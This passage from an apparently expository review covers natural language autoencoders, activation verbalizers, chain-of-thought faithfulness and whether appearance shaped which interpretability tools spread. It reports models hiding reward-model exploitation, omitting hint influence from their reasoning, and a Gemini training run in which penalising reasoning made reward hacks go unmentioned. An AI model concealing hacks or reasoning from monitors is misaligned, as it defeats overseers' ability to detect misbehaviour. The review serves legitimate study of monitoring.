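The study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own configuration. Larger NLAs are more accurate. Zhang and Turner cite figures showing that 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes were true of the input, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. That verbalizer, which is Anthropic's, had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of the Qwen NLAs. Nobody has reported a false-start experiment on a model of that size, so the ordinary start may matter more or less at that size.

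### What a verbalizer can answer without the activation

A description can also be true without revealing anything about the target model. For example, a reader could learn that "this text is about Korean history" from the text itself. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether verbalizers report anything beyond what can be learned from the input. They studied two older methods that answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without special training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the model for the task.

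The first test used questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency a country uses. The baseline was the same language model, given the input text and the question but no activation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline answered 64% correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38%. For Ministral 8B, the baseline answered 68% correctly, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the activation beyond, perhaps, the input text.

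The activations did contain the input. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. This did about as well as LIT on most question types.

Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the target model on their biographies, so that it had learned facts the verbalizer had not. LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes. When the researchers also trained the verbalizer on the biographies, LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. When they trained only the verbalizer, the averages were 27% and 37%. The verbalizers did just as well when the target model had not learned the facts, so their answers probably came from their own training.

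A linear probe trained on the activations averaged only 25% on the same attributes, so the facts may have been hard for any method to extract. This possibility weakens the zero scores as evidence against verbalizers, but it doesn't affect the evidence from correct answers about facts that the target model had never learned.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, which describe an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes an NLA's statements stronger evidence, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports similar problems with verbalizers that answer questions, and many of their successes could come from paraphrasing the nearby text. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full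 input would probably do well on their evaluations too. The scores can be used to compare NLAs with each other, but they can't show that an NLA provides more than the input does.

The same question applies to the best practical result for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the kind of model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and hide this. An AI agent investigated the model and won if it found this motive. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA mostly helped the agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

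The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had absorbed the same fabricated documents about reward models and could have recalled them from its own weights instead of reading them from the activation. However, NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models in general, and previous research had found features for reward-model bias at the earlier layer but not at the later one. If the verbalizer had relied only on memory, the layer should have mattered less. The source of the information may not matter to an auditor who only needs a lead, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment.

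### Identifying a state and describing it

The false-start experiment shows that a description can be mostly false and still be enough to reconstruct the right activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is possible because reconstruction only requires a text to identify the activation, which means containing enough information to distinguish it from others. The text doesn't have to describe what the activation does in the model.

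In their example, the first clause of a description ties the state to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and the second explains it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first clause alone. If so, deleting the second clause, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score only by moving the estimate closer to the activation, and a false clause that moved it equally close would raise the score by the same amount.

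Some experiments support this. Denamganaï used a released reconstructor to score how well descriptions fitted an activation. For each of 40 conversations, it scored the verbalizer's own description above descriptions of eight other conversations, in all 320 comparisons. But it scored the original above versions with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time. That test covered 35 conversations and had a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is not clearly better than chance.

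The test assumes that the original descriptions were true. Many claims in such descriptions are false, so some of the comparisons were probably between two false claims, and there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to do better with either. But the result does show that changing a single claim affects the score far less than changing the subject.

Dingeto also changed claims one at a time in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. This is a lower bound, because a control that added a topic known to be in the activation detected it only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing whole descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. The reconstruction seems to depend most on the general subject, which is spread over many words.

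Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some contrary evidence. When they deleted claims from descriptions, removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that removing false but relevant claims also increased the error more than removing irrelevant ones, as expected if the score measures closeness to the subject, and that true claims do better because they tend to be closest. Both trends were noisy. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test statements about what the model was doing.

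The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments that changed the model's activations. For the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbalizer's description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the scale was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The edit had the intended effect about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

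This supports the claim that the model was planning its rhyme, but less strongly than the Texas experiment described earlier supported its attribution graph. The edit contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned. Adding the same vector to a couplet where the model had no reason to plan for "rabbit" would help test this. If "mouse" appeared just as often there, the experiment would provide little evidence for the original description.

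In a second experiment, the prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, which did not name the new answer, and added the resulting vector at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

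Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words led to states that influence the model. But they argue that the evidence for this came from the steering, and that a misleading word that led to the same state would have had an equally high reconstruction score. They also doubt that the second experiment revealed a "belief" about rewards, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs could have responded in the same way.

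They are right about the score, and their point about "belief" is fair. But the interventions still tested some of the claims in the descriptions. If the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the plan should change the rhyme, and it often did. Experiments that could have refuted a description can therefore support it as an account of the model, one claim at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work much this way, backing up each of their case studies with another method.

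Other methods help least with the claims that matter most for safety. Anthropic's NLAs suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Claude almost never voiced this suspicion on the benchmark. Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect it. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured suspicion, and steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested moved it in the expected direction.

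These results show that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that represents artificial prompts or a benchmark's format could produce the same pattern. The model could recognise the format without concluding that it is being tested. A developer would need to know which is happening before deciding whether to trust Claude's good behaviour in the test.

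Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check based on the rabbit experiment. Researchers would edit one clause about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that clause, and they should mark it as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. They would also print the clauses that identify a state separately from those that explain it, so readers can tell which ones the score supports.

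### Changing what training rewards

Several researchers have tried to make the descriptions more truthful by changing the training. The obvious approach is to reward claims that the reconstruction depends on, which Dingeto tried in two ways. The reward went up both times, but a separate audit found no improvement in the claims. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

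Rewarding accuracy about the input works better, at least for improving that accuracy. In an informal experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, a bonus for names and numbers that appear in the input raised the share of matches from 12% to 42% over 800 steps, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. But a verbalizer can get this bonus by copying the input, which the reader already has, and the bonus doesn't reward more accurate descriptions of the model's own processing.

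Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They point out that the usual loss can miss useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and is described as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the description gets no reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose "right".

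On three open models, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions as those from standard training, and a smaller share of their claims was unsupported. That share fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Most claims were still unsupported, and neither the new reward nor the old one requires descriptions to be true.

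Dingeto's own solution, RECAP, trains the target model with small added classifiers that keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. New verbalizers then stated these facts correctly almost every time in the artificial stories, but only 44% to 46% of the time in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. A separate probe could still distinguish most true claims about the chosen facts from false ones in Pythia-160M. RECAP requires developers to change the model they want to study. They must also choose the facts in advance, so RECAP can't help with the unexpected findings, such as the mistranslated training data, that make an open-ended description useful.

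## Chain-of-thought read as the model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought is the prose reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It is usually in the user's own language and moves in steps towards a conclusion, so anyone who can follow an argument can read it. A heatmap or a list of features takes some training to read, and an activation verbalizer needs specially trained networks to turn numbers into prose.

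Researchers introduced chain-of-thought to improve answers, and prompting models to work step by step raised accuracy on many arithmetic and logic problems. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that many papers on this prompting also claimed that the text made models easier to interpret, which is true only if the text is faithful. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, that write long chains of thought. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it favours whatever text leads to correct answers, whether or not the text describes how the model reached them.

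### Doing the work or justifying the answer

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in a row before it produces a token. But each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps.

In one question that Lanham and colleagues used, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and chose 7.2%. If it needed the written result to make that choice, the text did part of the computation. If it would have chosen 7.2% anyway, the text is post-hoc, meaning that the model settled on the conclusion before writing the reasons. Post-hoc text can still be accurate, but the model can get the right answer even if the text is inaccurate.

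To tell these cases apart, Lanham and colleagues changed the text of the chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed too. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. In one test, they cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. The last column of the table gives the average share of these answers that differed from the model's answer after the full chain.

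| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic puzzles (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model's answers depended much more on its chain of thought for the algebra problems than for the easy science questions, where it had almost no effect. On the logic puzzles, the chain of thought changed many answers without making them noticeably more accurate, so a gain in accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model relies on its chain of thought.

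A second test inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, with similar results. In the television problem, the mistake was 20% in place of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Two further tests were meant to detect computation that a reader would not see. Replacing the text with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over no reasoning, so extra processing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, so the useful information was probably in the meaning rather than the exact wording.

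Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Larger models also relied less on their reasoning in addition problems, and models of every size relied less on it when the sums were easier.

These tests show whether the answer depends on the text, but they cannot detect influences the text omits, because an answer can depend on every written step and also on something the model never wrote.

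### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to check whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues added a cue to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. The models chose the favoured option more often, but they gave other reasons for their answers and did not mention the cue.

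Later studies turned this into a standard test. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the questions where the answer switches to the hinted option.
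4. Count how many of the remaining chains of thought mention the hint.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 four-option questions, each with and without a hint. The hint leaves 140 answers unchanged, moves 50 to the hinted option and moves 10 to one of the other two options. The model's reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of the 50 cases where the answer moved to the hinted option, a rate of 40%. The other 150 questions don't count, because nothing suggests that the hint determined those answers.

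Some of the 50 switches may be accidents, since models often change their answer when a prompt changes slightly. There were 10 stray switches, about five to each of two options, so we would expect about five switches to the hinted option even if the model ignored the hint. If none of those five chains mentioned the hint, the corrected rate is 20 ÷ 45, or 44%.

The test works because the researcher planted the cause, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow in their wolf photographs. A reader who saw only the reasoning for option C would have no reason to suspect that the professor had influenced the answer.

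### What reasoning models mention

Reasoning models do better on this test than older models, but they still leave out many hints. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used six types of hint and reported lower rates, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence of a faithful one.

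*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest of these tests, applied the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models. The 498 questions came from two benchmarks, one covering 57 school and professional subjects and the other graduate-level science. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

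Models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others. They acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, but 53.9% of those that gave a professor's opinion. The other types were a visual pattern that marked an option, an answer in the question's metadata, a glimpse of the grading scheme, and an answer key obtained improperly.

These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For the professor hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such differences in method may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% in one study and 39% in another, although the hints also differed.

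*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second analysis of the same models, used a keyword search on 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted wrong answer. For the professor hints, the words "professor", "expert" or "authority" appeared in the reasoning or the final answer 97.6% of the time. The language model used as a judge in *Lie to Me* found an acknowledgement in only 53.9% of the same kind of case. The two methods can disagree when a chain of thought mentions that a professor favours C, then turns to the subject matter and presents C as the result of that analysis. A keyword search counts this as a mention, but a reader would conclude that the professor's opinion had made no difference.

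Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that users see. Across all hint types, the keywords appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the hints that the reasoning mentions. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, but the counts don't establish that. Answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so they omit most of it. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are also common words that could appear in thousands of tokens of reasoning without referring to a hint.

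Hints are artificial, so it matters whether the problem also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in reasoning about ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the question swaps the rivers. If it gives a different line of argument each time, the arguments probably did not determine the answers. The study found such cases in reasoning models too, though less often than in other models.

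### When a missing hint is only an omission

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any short account of it in words has to leave things out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other factors correctly.

They ran the test on three small language models, and at least 80% of the relevant chains did not mention the hint. They then replaced the whole text of those chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the models had been relying on text that the hint test had classed as unfaithful.

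They also tried to separate the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and reasoning c. Let x′ be the prompt with the hint and c′ the reasoning the model writes in response to it. The two effects are

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and reasoning. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Keeping the original prompt but using the reasoning the model wrote when given the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25.

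With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and dataset, and sometimes larger than the direct effect, even though these chains never mentioned the hint. When the hint was in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger.

This shows that the text influenced the answer, but such text can still mislead its reader. Suppose a model writes a one-sided case for C because the professor favours C. The case makes C more likely, so it is part of the computation. It is also a rationalisation, because the professor's opinion determined which side the model argued. A reader cannot learn from it whether the model would have chosen C without that opinion.

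Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this share rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 samples. They interpret the increase as a sign that the omissions were mostly due to incompleteness. But if each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. A user normally reads one chain, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time.

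The extra samples barely helped with hints in the metadata or in visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random variation would have raised all the curves similarly. However, a hint that models mention once in a thousand chains would also produce an almost flat curve.

The language model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the mentions they identified by reading the chains themselves, and only 36% of those it reported were real. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the main tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, so their argument doesn't depend on the language model's judgments, but the 80% figure might.

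Other researchers have tested influences that are part of the question itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used roughly 5,300 questions about some 3,400 photographs, and removed one object from the photograph for each question with image-editing software. Eight models answered each question before and after the change. If removing a backpack shifts a model's answer probabilities a lot, a faithful explanation should mention the backpack. The chains of thought sometimes left out objects whose removal had a large effect and mentioned others that hardly mattered.

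Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched the effects better than reasoning written beforehand. The fact that reasoning comes before an answer is therefore weak evidence that it produced the answer. The study used a prompt to elicit the text and switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes where possible, so reasoning models might behave differently.

### Training for text that people like to read

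Readability has influenced how developers train reasoning models. DeepSeek first trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of good reasoning. Its chains of thought mixed languages and were hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1 (2025), the company added a language-consistency reward, which increased with the proportion of words in the intended language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer to read text in one language.

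The language reward selects for legibility, like the penalty that keeps an activation verbalizer's descriptions in normal English. It doesn't reward the model for omitting anything, and nobody has shown that it made the reasoning less faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% in the test by Chua and Evans, far above the non-reasoning model's 7%, but isolating the reward's effect would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without it. The loss in performance suggests that the mixed-language text was slightly more useful to the model, so the best text for readers can differ from the best text for the computation.

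Rewarding the content of the text is riskier. Ferreira and colleagues found that choosing responses with a reward model can increase a model's reliance on forbidden information much faster than its admissions of that reliance. Chua and Evans report further evidence that reward models lead to less faithful responses, and suggest that this is one reason non-reasoning models scored so low. Developers usually train those models to produce text that people approve of, and the reasoning is part of that text.

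Training can also make a model rely more on a hint without rewarding it for omitting the hint from its reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. A model that always copied the hint would score 75% without doing any arithmetic, and accuracy under ordinary reinforcement learning levelled off near that score. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints more often but mentioned them in its reasoning only occasionally. Chen and colleagues found a more extreme result in models that learned to exploit hints for reward, which mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

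*Faithfulness as Information Flow* also tested training changes that made the answer depend more on the written reasoning and less directly on the prompt. These changes made hint use more visible. With one of them, the model also solved substantially more problems when the hint was wrong, so that change seems to have reduced the model's reliance on the hint as well as its failure to mention it.

The clearest example of harmful selection comes from an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words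 associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of the number of hacks, these figures can be combined. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there were 126, of which about 46 were silent and 80 were open. Silent hacks had roughly quadrupled, while open ones had fallen by only a tenth. Since the use of hacking vocabulary fell by much more, the model was probably also writing less about the hacks it still mentioned. A developer who measured hacking by reading the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working.

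In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The training objective selected the cleaner text without anyone at Google preferring it or choosing to keep it. It improved the text's appearance by removing true information about the model's behaviour, so appeal and faithfulness are negatively correlated here, in terms of the selection model described earlier. Google's penalty acted on what the reasoning disclosed, unlike DeepSeek's reward, which acted on the language of the reasoning.

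Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether such training makes reasoning less useful for oversight. Part of the conflict is probably due to differences in what the reward applied to.

### An explanation, or evidence about the model

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating chain-of-thought text as an explanation of how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues accept that the text helps models communicate and can help people notice bad behaviour. But they think claims about a model's reasoning need further checks, including experiments that link the text to what happens inside the network.

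Other researchers think the hint test gives too bleak a picture because its hints are so easy to use. A model can copy the letter C from a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in its reasoning. If a task requires more steps in a row than the model's layers can carry out, the model has to write intermediate results in its reasoning. According to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that chains of thought were more faithful when a model needed them to complete its task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that the reasoning can be highly informative even when it is not strictly faithful. The results of Lanham and colleagues fit this view, since the model relied on its written reasoning far more for hard algebra than for easy science.

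The argument from necessity implies that the text must contain whatever the task requires, but not that it must mention everything that influenced the model. A model might need to write out a long calculation and still leave out why it preferred one method to another. The argument also depends on the model, since the results on model size suggest that a larger model may not need written steps for a problem that a smaller one can solve only with them.

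The two sides often want to use the text for different purposes. To be useful for detecting misbehaviour, it only has to contain a warning often enough to be worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. In the Google run, a perfect reader of the reasoning would have caught 89% of the hacks at the start of training and 64% at the end. Either detection rate could be valuable to a developer who has no better method.

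An explanation of a single answer has to meet a higher standard. If the reasoning states a plan to exploit the grading and the solution then does so, that is good evidence of what happened. If the reasoning states no such plan, the reader can't conclude that there was none, because 36% of the hacks at the end of the Google run left no trace in the text. Similarly, a chain of thought that mentions the professor's hint gives the reader something to check, but one that gives only sound arguments for C doesn't show whether the model relied on the hint, because it would write the same thing either way.

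The text's reliability may also change from one model to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring this text as a "new and fragile opportunity", partly because rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no direct reason to keep its reasoning legible or faithful. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) likewise warns that different training methods, different data or larger models could make the text less useful for monitoring, and proposes tests to track this. By late 2026, models were doing more of their work without visible reasoning, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had designed its Astra model to work partly outside the usual sequence of written steps. A faithfulness score from an older model is therefore weak evidence about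 a newer one, even if the newer model's reasoning reads just as well.

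## Whether appearance was what decided

The six tools differ in what makes them readable, and different people chose them for different reasons. Appearance could have determined the choice in some cases and mattered little in others.

| Tool | Source of its readability | Who selected, and by what | Test that exposed a problem | Use that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | The input image, which the map partly copies | Researchers, by comparing pictures | Random weights; maps for two different classes | Seeing what the early and middle layers pass on |
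| Attention maps | Human word preferences, since large weights often fall on words a person would pick | Researchers, for translation quality and then for easy figures | Changing the weights without changing the answer | Choosing which attention heads to test |
| Neuron labels | The choice of the strongest examples | Researchers by eye, then scores from a language model | Other texts, and words missing from the top examples | An index of where to look |
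| Sparse autoencoder features | The structure of the data, since single words already carry meaning | Researchers, by reconstruction, label scores and striking examples | Networks with random weights; partly random dictionaries | Finding concepts nobody had named |
| Activation verbalizers | A language model's fluency, learned from its summaries | Developers, through the starting texts and a penalty for drifting from them | Starting from false summaries | Leads for auditors |
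| Chain-of-thought | Training on human text | Developers, for better answers; sometimes reward models | Hints planted in the prompt | Monitoring for misbehaviour |

### What the inventors offered as evidence

The evidence that researchers give for a new tool shows what they expect their colleagues to value. The evidence for guided backpropagation was a set of sharper pictures, and researchers defended some related tools in the same way. Chaszczewicz quotes SmoothGrad's inventors, who wrote that no ground truth existed for a quantitative evaluation, so they would "follow prior work" and judge the heatmaps by eye. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) describes the tools that followed the plain gradient largely as improvements in visual quality. Some reduced noise, while others, including guided backpropagation, used rules of thumb to change the backward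 pass and got "visually appealing results". Three years after guided backpropagation failed its tests, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) still presented guided backpropagation's extra rule as a way to get fewer highlighted pixels and a slightly sharper picture.

Even among heatmap tools, appearance did not always decide. Simonyan and colleagues tested the plain gradient by using it to locate objects, and Sundararajan and colleagues based integrated gradients on formal requirements.

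Except with heatmaps, appearance was rarely the main argument for a tool. Attention raised translation scores, and chain-of-thought raised accuracy. OpenAI scored neuron labels by how well they predicted activations and reported that most did badly, so it was not judging them by appearance alone. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders to reconstruct activations. The papers that introduced these tools also included striking examples, but they don't show how much those examples helped the tools spread.

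### How often researchers go beyond examples

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning reasonable-looking individual examples that the researchers may have hand-picked. Another 58% evaluated their method quantitatively, and 22% ran a user study. Experts in the relevant field took part in 23% of those user studies, or about 5% of all the papers.

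Many of the measurements also came close to measuring appearance. Of the papers that reported numbers, 73 measured a single property, often coherence, the review's term for plausibility. For a slightly larger set of papers, Nauta and colleagues list about 60 that compared explanations with what researchers expected from domain knowledge, about 30 that deleted or added inputs in order of importance and observed the output, and five that randomised the model's weights. The weight test became well known only in late 2018, too late for many of these papers to use. Practice did improve over the period, as the share of papers that relied on examples alone fell.

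A newer count suggests that the improvement continued. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 recent papers from three machine learning conferences. By this count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study. These figures count claims, so a weak test counts as much as a strong one. The model also agreed with human readers on 88% of the answers in a sample of only 25.

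Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found far fewer user studies. Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, 253 used a phrase such as "user evaluation", and 128 of those tested their method on people, or 0.7% of the total. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed user studies described only in the main text. That may account for much of the gap between 0.7% and the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found at leading conferences. Some researchers justified not running a user study by treating their explanations as "intuitively obvious" because these were short or in ordinary language. Many of those who did run a study asked people only whether the output seemed explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

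Few papers collected formal ratings from users, so if appearance decided which tools survived, it mostly did so through authors and reviewers looking at examples. The low counts of user studies aren't evidence that faithfulness went untested, because user studies don't measure it. The surveys show that many papers gave reviewers little besides examples to judge by. They don't show that reviewers preferred the better-looking tools, because none of them compares accepted papers with rejected ones.

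### How practitioners choose and read tools

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how 25 people from universities and companies chose between explanations that disagreed. The explanations were for a network that predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven facts, such as age and number of previous crimes. Both explanations in a pair used the same kind of bar chart, so they were about equally legible. Participants knew which tool had made each one.

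Participants gave three main reasons for their choices. In 33% of cases they preferred a tool for its theory or because it was newer, in 32% because its explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% because they thought LIME and SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, suited tabular data. Plausibility therefore influenced about as many choices as a tool's reputation. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, including ease of implementation, good documentation and ease of understanding. Five had no way to decide, and only two proposed measuring something such as fidelity to the model.

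Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had chosen a particular tool, and allowed several answers. The most common reason was ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%), followed by popularity (47.1%) and rigorous research (29.4%). The list of answers did not include clear or convincing output, so the survey could hardly have detected selection by appearance, and its results are not strong evidence that convenience mattered more. Popularity could also be the result of earlier selection by appearance. On a separate question about checking correctness, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge and 35.3% had used a quantitative measure. Another 14.7% had not checked, but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

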